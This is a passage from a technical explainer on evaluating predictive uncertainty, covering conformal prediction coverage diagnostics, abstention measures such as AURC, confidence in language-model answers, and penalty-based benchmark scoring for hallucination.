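Calibration for every combination of features would mean that each stated probability equals the true probability for that exact combination. This faces the same obstacle as coverage. Suppose no two scans are alike, and 80% of the scans in a sample are benign. Each scan may have had an 80% chance of being benign, or the features may fully determine every diagnosis in a pattern too irregular to detect. The sample would look the same in both cases, so a range guaranteed to contain the true probability for one scan must include 0% and 100% as well as 80%.

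*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs of this kind for the mean or median outcome at given features. For an outcome coded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability of a 1. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) concludes that, without assumptions, such quantities cannot be known more accurately than future outcomes can be predicted.

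### Claims about single patients

Medical papers sometimes present the average guarantee as a guarantee about one patient. Jessica Hullman lists this first among common misconceptions in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. The main example is *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a *Nature Medicine* commentary in which Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues write that conformal prediction provides "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

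A patient with a headache might receive a list of possible diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the right one with 95% confidence. But if 3% of patients with headaches have a brain haemorrhage, the lists could omit that diagnosis for 60% of the patients who have one and still reach 95% coverage overall, provided they contain the right diagnosis for about 97% of the other patients.

Banerji and colleagues also write that the list will be long if the model is overconfident. This is true if the model is overconfident about patients in general, because calibration then loosens the threshold for everyone. But if it is overconfident only about one unusual patient, that patient's list stays short.

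Other papers use similar language. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a paper on skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as an average, then adds that the method gives an uncertainty bound for each individual. *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* discusses conformal prediction as a method for individual patients. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) reviews 14 clinical papers and concludes that the method gives important insight into the accuracy of individual predictions.

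These descriptions are partly right, since each patient's set depends on her own features. But as Hullman explains, using a patient's features to build her set does not guarantee coverage for patients with those features. All four people who wrote the *Nature Medicine* commentary later contributed to a more cautious review, *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which describes the statistical frameworks for rigorous personal assessments as "currently incomplete".

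Hullman also criticises sceptics who dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest one guarantees only average coverage. Other versions guarantee coverage for each class or for groups chosen in advance.

### Coverage by group and by class

The simplest check is to calculate coverage separately for each group g:

C_g = (cases in g whose set contains the outcome) / (cases in g).

Coverage figures for each group are easy to explain, but the evaluator has to choose the right groups. If coverage is poor only for older women with small tumours, separate figures for age, sex and tumour size may all look acceptable.

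Coverage estimates from small groups are also noisy. If true coverage is 90% in every group and an evaluator tests 20 groups of 50 cases each, the lowest of the 20 results will be about 81% on average, just by chance. An evaluator who reports the worst group should therefore include its error bar and the number of groups tested, and ideally confirm the result on new cases.

Evaluators can also group cases by their true class. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2026) points out that good average coverage can hide classes with poor coverage, especially when there are many classes. A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each class, but this needs enough cases in each class. With a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so every prediction set includes its label. Lavi and colleagues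 instead estimate how common each label is among similar cases and combine this with the model's probabilities. In 15 of 16 comparisons on images and text, their method had the largest share of classes that reached the target coverage.

Coverage by class measures something different from coverage by group. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a malignant tumour, and nothing in the scan shows which ones. The set {benign} has 95% coverage for patients with this kind of scan but 0% for malignant tumours. The doctor cannot know the class in advance, so the low figure does not mean that conditional coverage has failed. But a hospital that wants to find the cancers may still consider 0% unacceptable.

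For numerical outcomes, grouping cases by their true value can be misleading. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a normally distributed outcome with a correct interval. If the evaluator puts the most extreme outcomes in their own group, coverage in that group is zero, because the interval is meant to miss those outcomes.

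### Coverage gap

The coverage gap combines the results for G groups in one number:

coverage gap = (1/G) × Σ |C_g − (1 − α)|.

A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its number of cases. In the opening example, the two groups miss the 90% target by 0.30 and 0.10. The unweighted gap is 0.20, and the weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15.

Like expected calibration error, the coverage gap lets opposite errors within a group cancel and counts chance deviations as error. Even when true coverage is exactly 90% in every group, as intended, the gap averages about 0.03 with 50 cases per group. It also doesn't show whether coverage is too low or too high.

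When no natural groups exist, researchers often use a clustering program to group cases with similar features. The program has no information about which features affect coverage, so it may group the cases by irrelevant ones.

### Coverage by set size

Grouping cases by the size of their sets avoids having to choose features. For each size k,

coverage at size k = (sets of size k that contain the true label) / (sets of size k),

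and the size-stratified coverage score is the lowest of these values. In the opening example it is 0.60, which immediately exposes the unreliable one-label sets.

This check cannot find problems among cases whose sets are the same size. The tumour intervals with a half-width of 3.84 mm all fall into one group with 90% coverage, even though coverage is only 80% for half of the tumours.

Most classifiers also can't achieve exactly 90% coverage at every set size, because coverage is always 100% for sets that contain every label and 0% for empty sets. Coverage below the target is more worrying than coverage above it, so the results for the small sets that people act on are usually the most useful.

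### Worst-slab coverage

Worst-slab coverage searches for a problem group automatically. A slab contains all cases for which a weighted sum of the features lies in some range, such as

80 ≤ age + 2 × tumour diameter ≤ 100.

The program tries many combinations of weights and ranges. It ignores slabs that contain less than a chosen share of the cases, such as 10%, and reports the lowest coverage among the rest. This can reveal low coverage that depends on several features together, but it works much better with numerical features than with categorical ones.

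The search also makes the worst coverage look lower than it is. A program that checks thousands of slabs will find one with many misses by chance, even if coverage is the same everywhere. Braun and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data in which every case had the same coverage. When they searched 1,000 directions, the reported worst coverage fell as the number of features grew. To avoid this bias, an evaluator can find the worst slab in one half of the test data and measure its coverage in the other half.

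### Predicting which cases will be missed

Braun and colleagues propose a more flexible test, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). If every case has 90% coverage, a case's features don't help predict whether its set will contain the outcome, and the best possible forecast is 90% for every case. If a classifier can make better forecasts than that, coverage must differ from 90% for some cases.

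The procedure is:

1. For each labelled test case, record Z = 1 if its set contains the outcome and Z = 0 if not.
2. Split the cases at random into five parts.
3. Train a classifier on four parts to predict the probability that Z = 1 from a case's features, then apply it to the fifth. Repeat this until every case has a forecast from a classifier that did not train on it.
4. Score these forecasts, and a constant forecast of 1 − α, with the same proper scoring rule.
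5. Subtract the classifier's average score from the constant forecast's. The result is the ERT.

Lower scores are better, so a positive ERT means that the classifier scored better than the constant forecast. The version that uses the Brier score is called L2-ERT, and it estimates the average squared difference between each case's coverage and the target.

Braun and colleagues recommend a simpler version, L1-ERT, which estimates the average absolute difference. It uses only whether the classifier's forecast is above or below the target. With a 90% target, L1-ERT is the average of the following amount over all cases.

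| Classifier's forecast | Set contains the outcome | Set misses the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Below 0.90 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

If coverage is exactly 90%, both rows average zero. In the opening example, suppose the classifier learns which quarter of cases has 60% coverage. Those cases contribute 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.30 on average, and the others contribute 0.10. L1-ERT is therefore 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15, which is the true average difference between coverage and 90%.

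An imperfect classifier can only lower this value on average. If a case's coverage differs from the target by 0.30 and the classifier puts it on the wrong side, the case contributes −0.30 instead of +0.30. The same holds for other proper scoring rules, because no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. The expected ERT is therefore a lower bound on the real deviation.

Three cautions apply when reading the result:

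- The bound holds for the expected value, so an estimate from a small test set can be too high by chance and needs an error bar.
- ERT also responds to an error in average coverage. If every case has 88% coverage, a classifier that always forecasts 88% beats the constant 90%, and L1-ERT is 0.02. The evaluator should therefore check average coverage first.
- An ERT near zero does not prove that coverage is even, since the classifier may have failed to find the pattern.

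The classifier's forecasts also estimate the coverage for each kind of case, so they show where it is too low or too high. ERT can be split into one part for coverage below the target and another for coverage above it. As a check, Braun and colleagues tested sets with 90% coverage for every case against a target of 80%. As expected, the part for coverage above the target was about 0.10 and the part for coverage below it was about zero.

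### How well the test works

Braun and colleagues compared ERT with older measures on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcome. They applied the measures to two sets of prediction intervals. The first set had nearly constant width and was calibrated on 3,000 cases. The second used the true distribution to give every case exactly 90% coverage. The table shows the results with 1,500 test cases.

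| Measure | Constant width | Exact coverage for every case |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation from 90% | 0.098 | 0 |
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Coverage gap | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage of the worst group | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |

Only L1-ERT clearly separated the two methods. The coverage gap and the worst group were calculated from clusters, which mixed cases with high and low coverage because seven of the eight features were irrelevant. Worst-slab coverage wrongly made the exact intervals look seriously flawed, and was still misleading with 50,000 test cases. The simulation suits ERT because a classifier can easily learn a pattern that depends on one feature.

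On real data, the choice of classifier greatly affects the measured L1-ERT. Braun and colleagues tested several classifiers on eight regression datasets and expressed each L1-ERT as a percentage of the highest value that any classifier found on that dataset. TabICL, a neural network for tables of data, averaged 73%. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees that each correct earlier errors, averaged 69%. Simple clustering averaged 34%. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default. It needed only 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor.

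They also used ERT to compare conformal methods and report that more even coverage often requires larger sets. The effect on size varies between datasets. On the bank8FM dataset, scaling each interval by the model's estimate of its error reduced L1-ERT from 0.098 to 0.014 and made the intervals 12% wider. On a dataset of Miami house prices, the same change reduced L1-ERT from 0.084 to 0.033 and made the intervals 11% narrower.

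The choice of scoring rule can change which score looks better. For images in 100 categories, L1-ERT favoured the LAC score (0.007, against 0.041 for APS), but ERT with log loss favoured APS (0.191, against 0.409 for LAC). Braun and colleagues attribute this to LAC's empty sets, which have zero coverage, because log loss penalises zero coverage heavily. On images of clothing, APS had an L1-ERT of 0.165 but an ERT of −0.260 with log loss. The classifier identified which cases had coverage above or below the target, but its exact probabilities scored worse than the constant forecast.

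Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier to predict coverage. Their index is the average distance between its forecasts and the target:

index = average of |forecast coverage − (1 − α)|.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the index approaches the true deviation as the data grow. Unlike ERT, it doesn't check the classifier's forecasts against outcomes. If coverage is 90% everywhere but the forecasts vary randomly between 85% and 95%, the index is above zero even though the true deviation is zero. To reduce this noise, they recalibrate the forecasts and average over five random splits. They also warn that a method's coverage can be as hard to learn as the full distribution of outcomes.

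### A benchmark of tabular models

De Melo Costa and colleagues used coverage by set size to compare models for tabular data (data in rows and columns). They tested 11 models on 112 datasets with up to 10,000 cases and ten classes, using the LAC score and a 90% target. Four of the models were foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many artificial tables. They also generated 20 synthetic datasets with high noise and poorly separated classes. The table shows AUC (the same measure as AUROC) and the lowest coverage at any set size.

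| Data and model | AUC | Worst coverage by set size |
|---|---|---|
| 112 datasets: TabICL (foundation model) | 0.890 ± 0.019 | 0.494 ± 0.076 |
| 112 datasets: LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.864 ± 0.022 | 0.544 ± 0.072 |
| 112 datasets: k-nearest neighbours | 0.815 ± 0.022 | 0.637 ± 0.064 |
| 20 synthetic datasets: foundation models | 0.924 ± 0.005 | 0.614 ± 0.081 |
| 20 synthetic datasets: boosted decision trees | 0.889 ± 0.007 | 0.840 ± 0.020 |

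De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude that foundation models predict better than decision trees but estimate uncertainty less reliably. On the 112 datasets, TabICL's worst coverage was only 0.05 lower than LightGBM's. The paper describes the ± values as standard deviations across datasets. If so, the difference is smaller than the variation between datasets, and the ranking could easily reverse on a particular dataset, although an average over all 112 would vary much less.

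That description is doubtful, because AUC would normally vary by far more than 0.02 between such different datasets. If the ± values are 95% error bars on the averages, the two models' ranges overlap heavily (0.418–0.570 and 0.472–0.616). Both models ran on the same datasets, so the best evidence would be the average per-dataset difference with an error bar, which the paper does not give.

The measure may also put accurate models at a disadvantage. An accurate model gives most cases a single label, so few cases get larger sets. If only three sets have two labels, and each has a 90% chance of containing the right one, there is a 27% chance that at least one will miss, which would cut coverage at that size to 67% or less. Because the measure takes the lowest coverage across sizes, such chance misses can determine the score. The researchers averaged over 15 repetitions, but this does not remove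 the bias.

Empty sets could have an even larger effect. LAC often returns them when a model's accuracy is above the coverage target. The paper doesn't say whether they count as a separate size. If they do, a single empty set reduces the score to zero, so the most accurate models would tend to score worst. This might explain why k-nearest neighbours, the model with the lowest AUC, had the best coverage score.

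The 0.226 gap on the synthetic datasets is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, but the measure has the same problems there. The benchmark is a good reason to check a foundation model's small sets before relying on them. It does not show that decision trees give more reliable uncertainty estimates in general.

### Does set size follow difficulty?

Many users treat a large set as a sign of a difficult case. A method that gives larger sets to harder cases is called adaptive. Researchers often measure difficulty by the rank of the true label, which is 1 if the model gives that label the highest probability, 2 if it gives it the second highest, and so on.

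The size of a prediction set may not reflect how hard a case is if the model's probabilities don't reflect it. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two images that a neural network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The first label was right, but the second was wrong, and the network ranked the true label 27th. A conformal method that uses only these probabilities will treat the two images almost alike.

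The network's raw scores for the labels contained more information. Converting scores to probabilities keeps only the differences between them, so scores of 30 and 20 give the same probabilities as 15 and 5. Akhavan Attar and colleagues therefore also use the overall level of the scores z:

familiarity = ln Σ exp(z_k).

This was 32.5 for the easy image and 14.1 for the hard one. The method multiplies each label's conformal score by a factor that grows with familiarity, so fewer labels pass the threshold for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

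On CIFAR-100, this reduced the mean size of APS sets from 6.91 to 6.49 at 95% coverage and from 13.29 to 11.48 at 97.5%. At 90% it made almost no difference. Whether harder cases get larger sets needs a separate test, because a smaller average size does not prove it.

Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, developed such a test. Grouping by the true label's rank gives very uneven groups, since a classifier with 80% accuracy puts 80% of cases at rank 1. They instead add slight noise to each image and measure how much the model's output changes. Images whose output changes more are usually harder. They sort the images by this measure, divide them into equally large groups and calculate two results:

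- the largest difference between any group's coverage and the target
- how closely the average set size in each group follows the average rank of the true label, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship

They tested nine image classifiers on ImageNet with a 90% target. Across the classifiers, the largest coverage error averaged 0.304 for LAC and 0.065 for APS. LAC's worst error, 0.463, occurred with one of the most accurate models, a Vision Transformer with 88% accuracy. Coverage can exceed the target by at most 0.10, so an error that large must be a shortfall, which means coverage in the worst group was about 44%. When a model's accuracy is so close to the target, LAC can give nearly every image a single label, and its coverage of hard images is then little better than the model's accuracy on them.

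Prediction sets can be larger for harder cases and still be too small. For ResNet18, a small image classifier, LAC scored 0.869 on the relationship between set size and difficulty, but coverage in the worst group was about 71%. An evaluator should therefore measure both coverage and set size among hard cases.

Jang and Lee also calibrated a separate threshold for each difficulty group. With LAC, this reduced the average of the largest coverage errors from 0.304 to 0.050. They used the same measure of difficulty to form the calibration and test groups, which favours their method. A test with other groups, or with ERT, would show whether the improvement extends to differences between cases that this measure does not capture.

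## Testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Some models may abstain, which means leaving a case unanswered or passing it to a person. Abstention reduces errors only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An evaluator can test this by sorting the cases by confidence and checking whether errors are more common among the low-confidence cases.

### Error against answer rate

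The answer rate is the share of cases that a model answers. Many papers call it "coverage", although it has nothing to do with the coverage of prediction sets. To plot error against answer rate:

1. Sort the n test cases from most to least confident.
2. For each k from 1 to n, count the errors among the k most confident cases.
3. Plot the share of errors among those k cases against the answer rate, k/n.

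Models A and C from the earlier sections each make 10 errors on 100 scans. Model A's confidence is 0.90 on every scan. Model C's confidence is 0.975 on 80 scans, where it makes 2 errors, and 0.60 on the other 20, where it makes 8. The table shows the average error if the evaluator breaks ties at random.

| Answer rate | Error, model A | Error, model C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.7% |
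| 80% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% |

Abstention cannot help model A, because its confidence does not distinguish its errors from its right answers. Answering only the 80 clear scans cuts model C's error rate from 10% to 2.5%. Abstaining on more than 20 scans does not reduce it further, because the clear scans all have the same confidence.

The 2.5% is a rough estimate, because 2 errors in 80 cases are compatible with a true error rate between 0.7% and 8.7% (95% Wilson interval). Choosing the confidence threshold that looks best on the test cases will also make the result too favourable, so the evaluator should choose it on separate cases.

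If a radiologist takes over the 20 doubtful scans and misreads one, the hospital ends up with 3 errors in 100 scans. But scans that are hard for the model may also be hard for her. If she misreads eight, the total is 10 again, and the hospital has paid for 20 extra readings without reducing the number of errors. Her error rate therefore has to be measured on the scans the model passes on, not on her usual workload.

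### AURC and the AUROC of confidence

The area under the curve of error against answer rate (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the k most confident cases) / k,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n. Lower is better. AURC is 0.100 for model A and 0.033 for model C.

The AUROC of confidence works like the usual AUROC, but compares right answers with wrong ones instead of positive cases with negative ones. Model C's 90 right and 10 wrong answers form 900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 78 × 8 = 624 pairs, and 252 pairs are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (624 + 126)/900 = 0.83. Every pair is tied for model A, so its AUROC is 0.50.

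Khallaf and Sharoff (*To Predict or Not to Predict?*, 2026) tested such measures on a model that labels sentences in several languages as simple or complex. When the model abstained on the 10% of sentences with the highest uncertainty, macro F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.85. If accuracy had risen by the same amount, between five and six of every ten withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with about two in ten for answers withheld at random. The uncertainty score would then have been useful, although many of the withheld answers would have been right.

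### Good ranking without calibration, and the reverse

Like the usual AUROC, both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a developer raises model C's 0.975 scores to 0.99 and its 0.60 scores to 0.98. The order stays the same, so AURC stays at 0.033 and AUROC at 0.83. But a score of 0.98 implies a 2% risk of error on scans where the model is wrong 40% of the time, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.088.

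This may not matter to a hospital that always has time to recheck 20 scans in 100, because it can recheck the 20 with the lowest confidence. But a hospital that rechecks every scan with a confidence below 0.90 would recheck none of them. Model A, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.50.

The choice of measure can therefore change which uncertainty score looks best. Khallaf and Sharoff compared a range of scores on nine measures of ranking, calibration and abstention, and found that the results were inconsistent across measures.

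### How AURC mixes accuracy with ranking

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, which lowers its AURC even if its confidence is useless for finding them. Suppose model D is right on 97 of 100 scans and gives every scan a confidence of 0.97. Its AURC is 0.030, slightly better than model C's, although its three errors have the same confidence as its right answers.

Researchers have proposed several corrections. Excess AURC subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would achieve with the same number of errors. Normalised AURC, which Khallaf and Sharoff credit to Vazhentsev and colleagues, rescales the result between a random and a perfect ranking:

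normalised AURC = (random AURC − AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC).

The AURC of a random ranking equals the model's overall error rate. AURC can be rescaled so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Model | Accuracy | AURC | Perfect AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0 | 0.50 |
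| C | 90% | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| D | 97% | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.50 |

Excess AURC hardly separates models C and D, which shows that, unlike normalised AURC, it does not remove the effect of accuracy. But a hospital choosing between the two models might prefer model D, which is wrong on only 3% of scans when it answers all of them. Normalised AURC is better for comparing confidence scores for one model, and the full curve is better for comparing different models.

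Another correction is to end the curve where the answer rate equals the model's accuracy. With a perfect ranking, all answers up to that point are correct, so the best possible area is zero for every model.

AURC also weights the most confident cases heavily. With 100 cases, an error on the most confident one adds 0.052 to the area, about 500 times as much as an error on the least confident one, because it counts at every answer rate and is the only answer at the lowest rate. Dividing the errors by all n cases instead of the k answered reduces that contribution to 0.010, but the resulting area still depends on accuracy. It is about 0.02 for model C and 0.015 for model D.

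### Confidence in free-text answers

When a language model answers in free text, an evaluator can get a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, from how much its repeated answers agree, or from the confidence it states.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers therefore get low probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer with 3 tokens has a probability of 0.86 and one with 20 tokens has 0.36. Averaging over the tokens reduces this effect. An answer's probability is also split among its different wordings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If a model gives each wording a probability of 0.45, the answer has a total probability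 of 0.90, which the probability of either wording alone understates.

To measure agreement, the evaluator asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. A program can group them by checking whether two answers imply each other, or by asking a language model whether they are equivalent. If seven of ten answers give the year 1912, the agreement is 0.7.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree exposes some errors but not others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, so at least half of the answers were the same wrong number. Answers can also differ without being wrong, as when a model asked to name a French river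 answers "Loire", "Seine" and "Rhône".

The third method is to ask the model for a probability, as ConfidenceBench did. Models' stated probabilities often cluster near 100%, which leaves many answers tied and hard to rank.

The AUROC of confidence works for scores on any scale, so an evaluator can use it to compare all three methods. The Brier score and calibration error require probabilities, so the evaluator would first have to convert a score such as the average log-probability of the tokens.

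### How the grader distorts the result

Someone also has to decide which free-text answers are right. Liang and colleagues note that papers use different criteria, such as whether an answer matches a reference answer exactly or has the same meaning. Many papers don't state their criterion, yet researchers compare results across them.

Random grading errors make a good confidence score look worse. Suppose a grader marks 9 of model C's 90 right answers as wrong, chosen at random. Of the 19 answers now marked wrong, 10 are real errors. The other 9 are right answers, and the confidence score can't separate them from the answers still marked right, so their expected AUROC is 0.50. The measured AUROC therefore falls from 0.83 to about (10 × 0.83 + 9 × 0.50)/19 = 0.67.

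Grading errors that depend on answer length can make a useless confidence score look good. A grader that counts the words shared with a short reference answer may mark down a correct but wordy answer. The product of token probabilities also falls with length, so it can seem to predict errors when it only reflects length. Santilli and colleagues found in 2025 that length biases both common graders and common uncertainty scores, which distorts comparisons between the scores.

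Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 40 of each are right. A score that gives every short answer the same high confidence and every long answer the same low confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, because short and long answers are equally likely to be right. If the grader wrongly rejects half of the right long answers, the measured AUROC rises to about 0.71, even though the score still depends only on length.

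| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 40 | 20 |
| Marked wrong | 10 | 30 |

The measured AUROC is (40 × 30 + ½ × (40 × 10 + 20 × 30))/(60 × 40) = 0.71. An evaluator can detect the problem by calculating AUROC separately for short and long answers, which gives 0.50 for each group. She should also have people grade a sample of the answers.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

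Most leaderboards for language models rank them by accuracy, which counts an abstention as an error. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on the other 40 and gets them all wrong, while the second abstains on 30 of them and gets 10 wrong. A penalty for wrong answers separates them:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
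| Guessing model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| Cautious model | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 10 = 30 |

Guessing can even raise a model's accuracy. If the guessing model happened to get 3 more questions right, it would lead by 63% to 60%, although its other 37 answers would be wrong.

With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, 1 point for a right one and 0 for an abstention, a model with a probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero if

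p > L / (1 + L).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile.

An equivalent rule gives t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that answering pays when p is above t. If a model answers exactly when its confidence exceeds t, its average score over all values of t from 0 to 1 is

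(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2,

where accuracy and the Brier score refer to its best guesses on all the questions. This is 0.905 for model A and 0.916 for model C. Testing a model at many penalties therefore measures much the same thing as asking for its confidence and scoring that.

### Grading as a cause of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that this kind of grading helps explain why language models still state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

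The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. A model that generates only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that, under certain conditions, including a weak form of calibration, the share of errors a model generates is at least about twice its error rate at telling the two apart. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

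A finished product can avoid these errors. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, also argues that hallucinations can be avoided.

The second part explains why later training has not solved the problem. If right answers earn 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. Developers who choose model versions by benchmark score will therefore tend to choose the ones that guess.

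They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating it in the instructions, as some school exams do. They argue that separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because the main leaderboards would still favour guessing.

### A test of stated penalties

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on four models using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered each question twice, checked whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The table shows the results when the instructions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

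| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored better with the check than without it.

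Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour even without the check. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still answered too often. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, once the instructions state the scoring, the check improves results even with no penalty. That result is less relevant to abstention, because in that test the model had to choose the better of its two answers and could not abstain.

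### Objections

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but not that leaderboards caused the models to guess or that new scoring rules would change how companies train them. Companies evidently have other reasons to reduce guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

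Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain when the instructions mention a penalty for wrong answers but still guess in ordinary conversations. Hiding the penalty would test ordinary behaviour better, but a model could then lose points only because its threshold for answering didn't match the evaluator's penalty.

The right penalty also depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding penalties to SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that grading without penalties encourages models to attempt every question, but points out that failed attempts can be useful in coding. A programmer who can test a proposed fix in a few seconds loses little when it fails, but may lose much more if the tests miss an error in the fix. A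 penalty therefore makes more sense for errors that are hard to detect.

Finally, answers do not always fit the categories of right, wrong and abstained. "Sometime in autumn" is a correct but vague answer to a question about a birthday. Accepting only exact dates would discourage such answers, but accepting any true statement would encourage answers too vague to be useful.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark with a penalty, which uses 3,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its main measures as

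- Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial answers + not attempted)

The net score applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is calculated only on the questions the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining or giving a partial answer.

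In late 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum reasoning effort. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. With about 1,000 questions not answered correctly, a rate near 50% has a 95% error bar of about ±3 percentage points, so chance does not explain these differences.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers but over three times as many wrong ones. By these estimates, it would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty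 for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

A model can also get a low rate by abstaining often, even if it can answer few questions correctly. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The rate also doesn't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Suppose the guessing model from the earlier example abstains on a random half of the questions.

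| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Guessing model, random abstention | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 |
| Cautious model | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 50 |

Random abstention lowers the rate from 100% to 29%, close to the cautious model's 25%, but it discards half of the right answers, a loss that the net score reflects.

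Learning more can raise the rate. If the cautious model learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would have 80 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Its rate would double to 50%, even though it made no new errors.

This affects the company's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, one more answer raises the index on average if its probability of being right is above

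1 / (3 − 2 × accuracy − hallucination rate).

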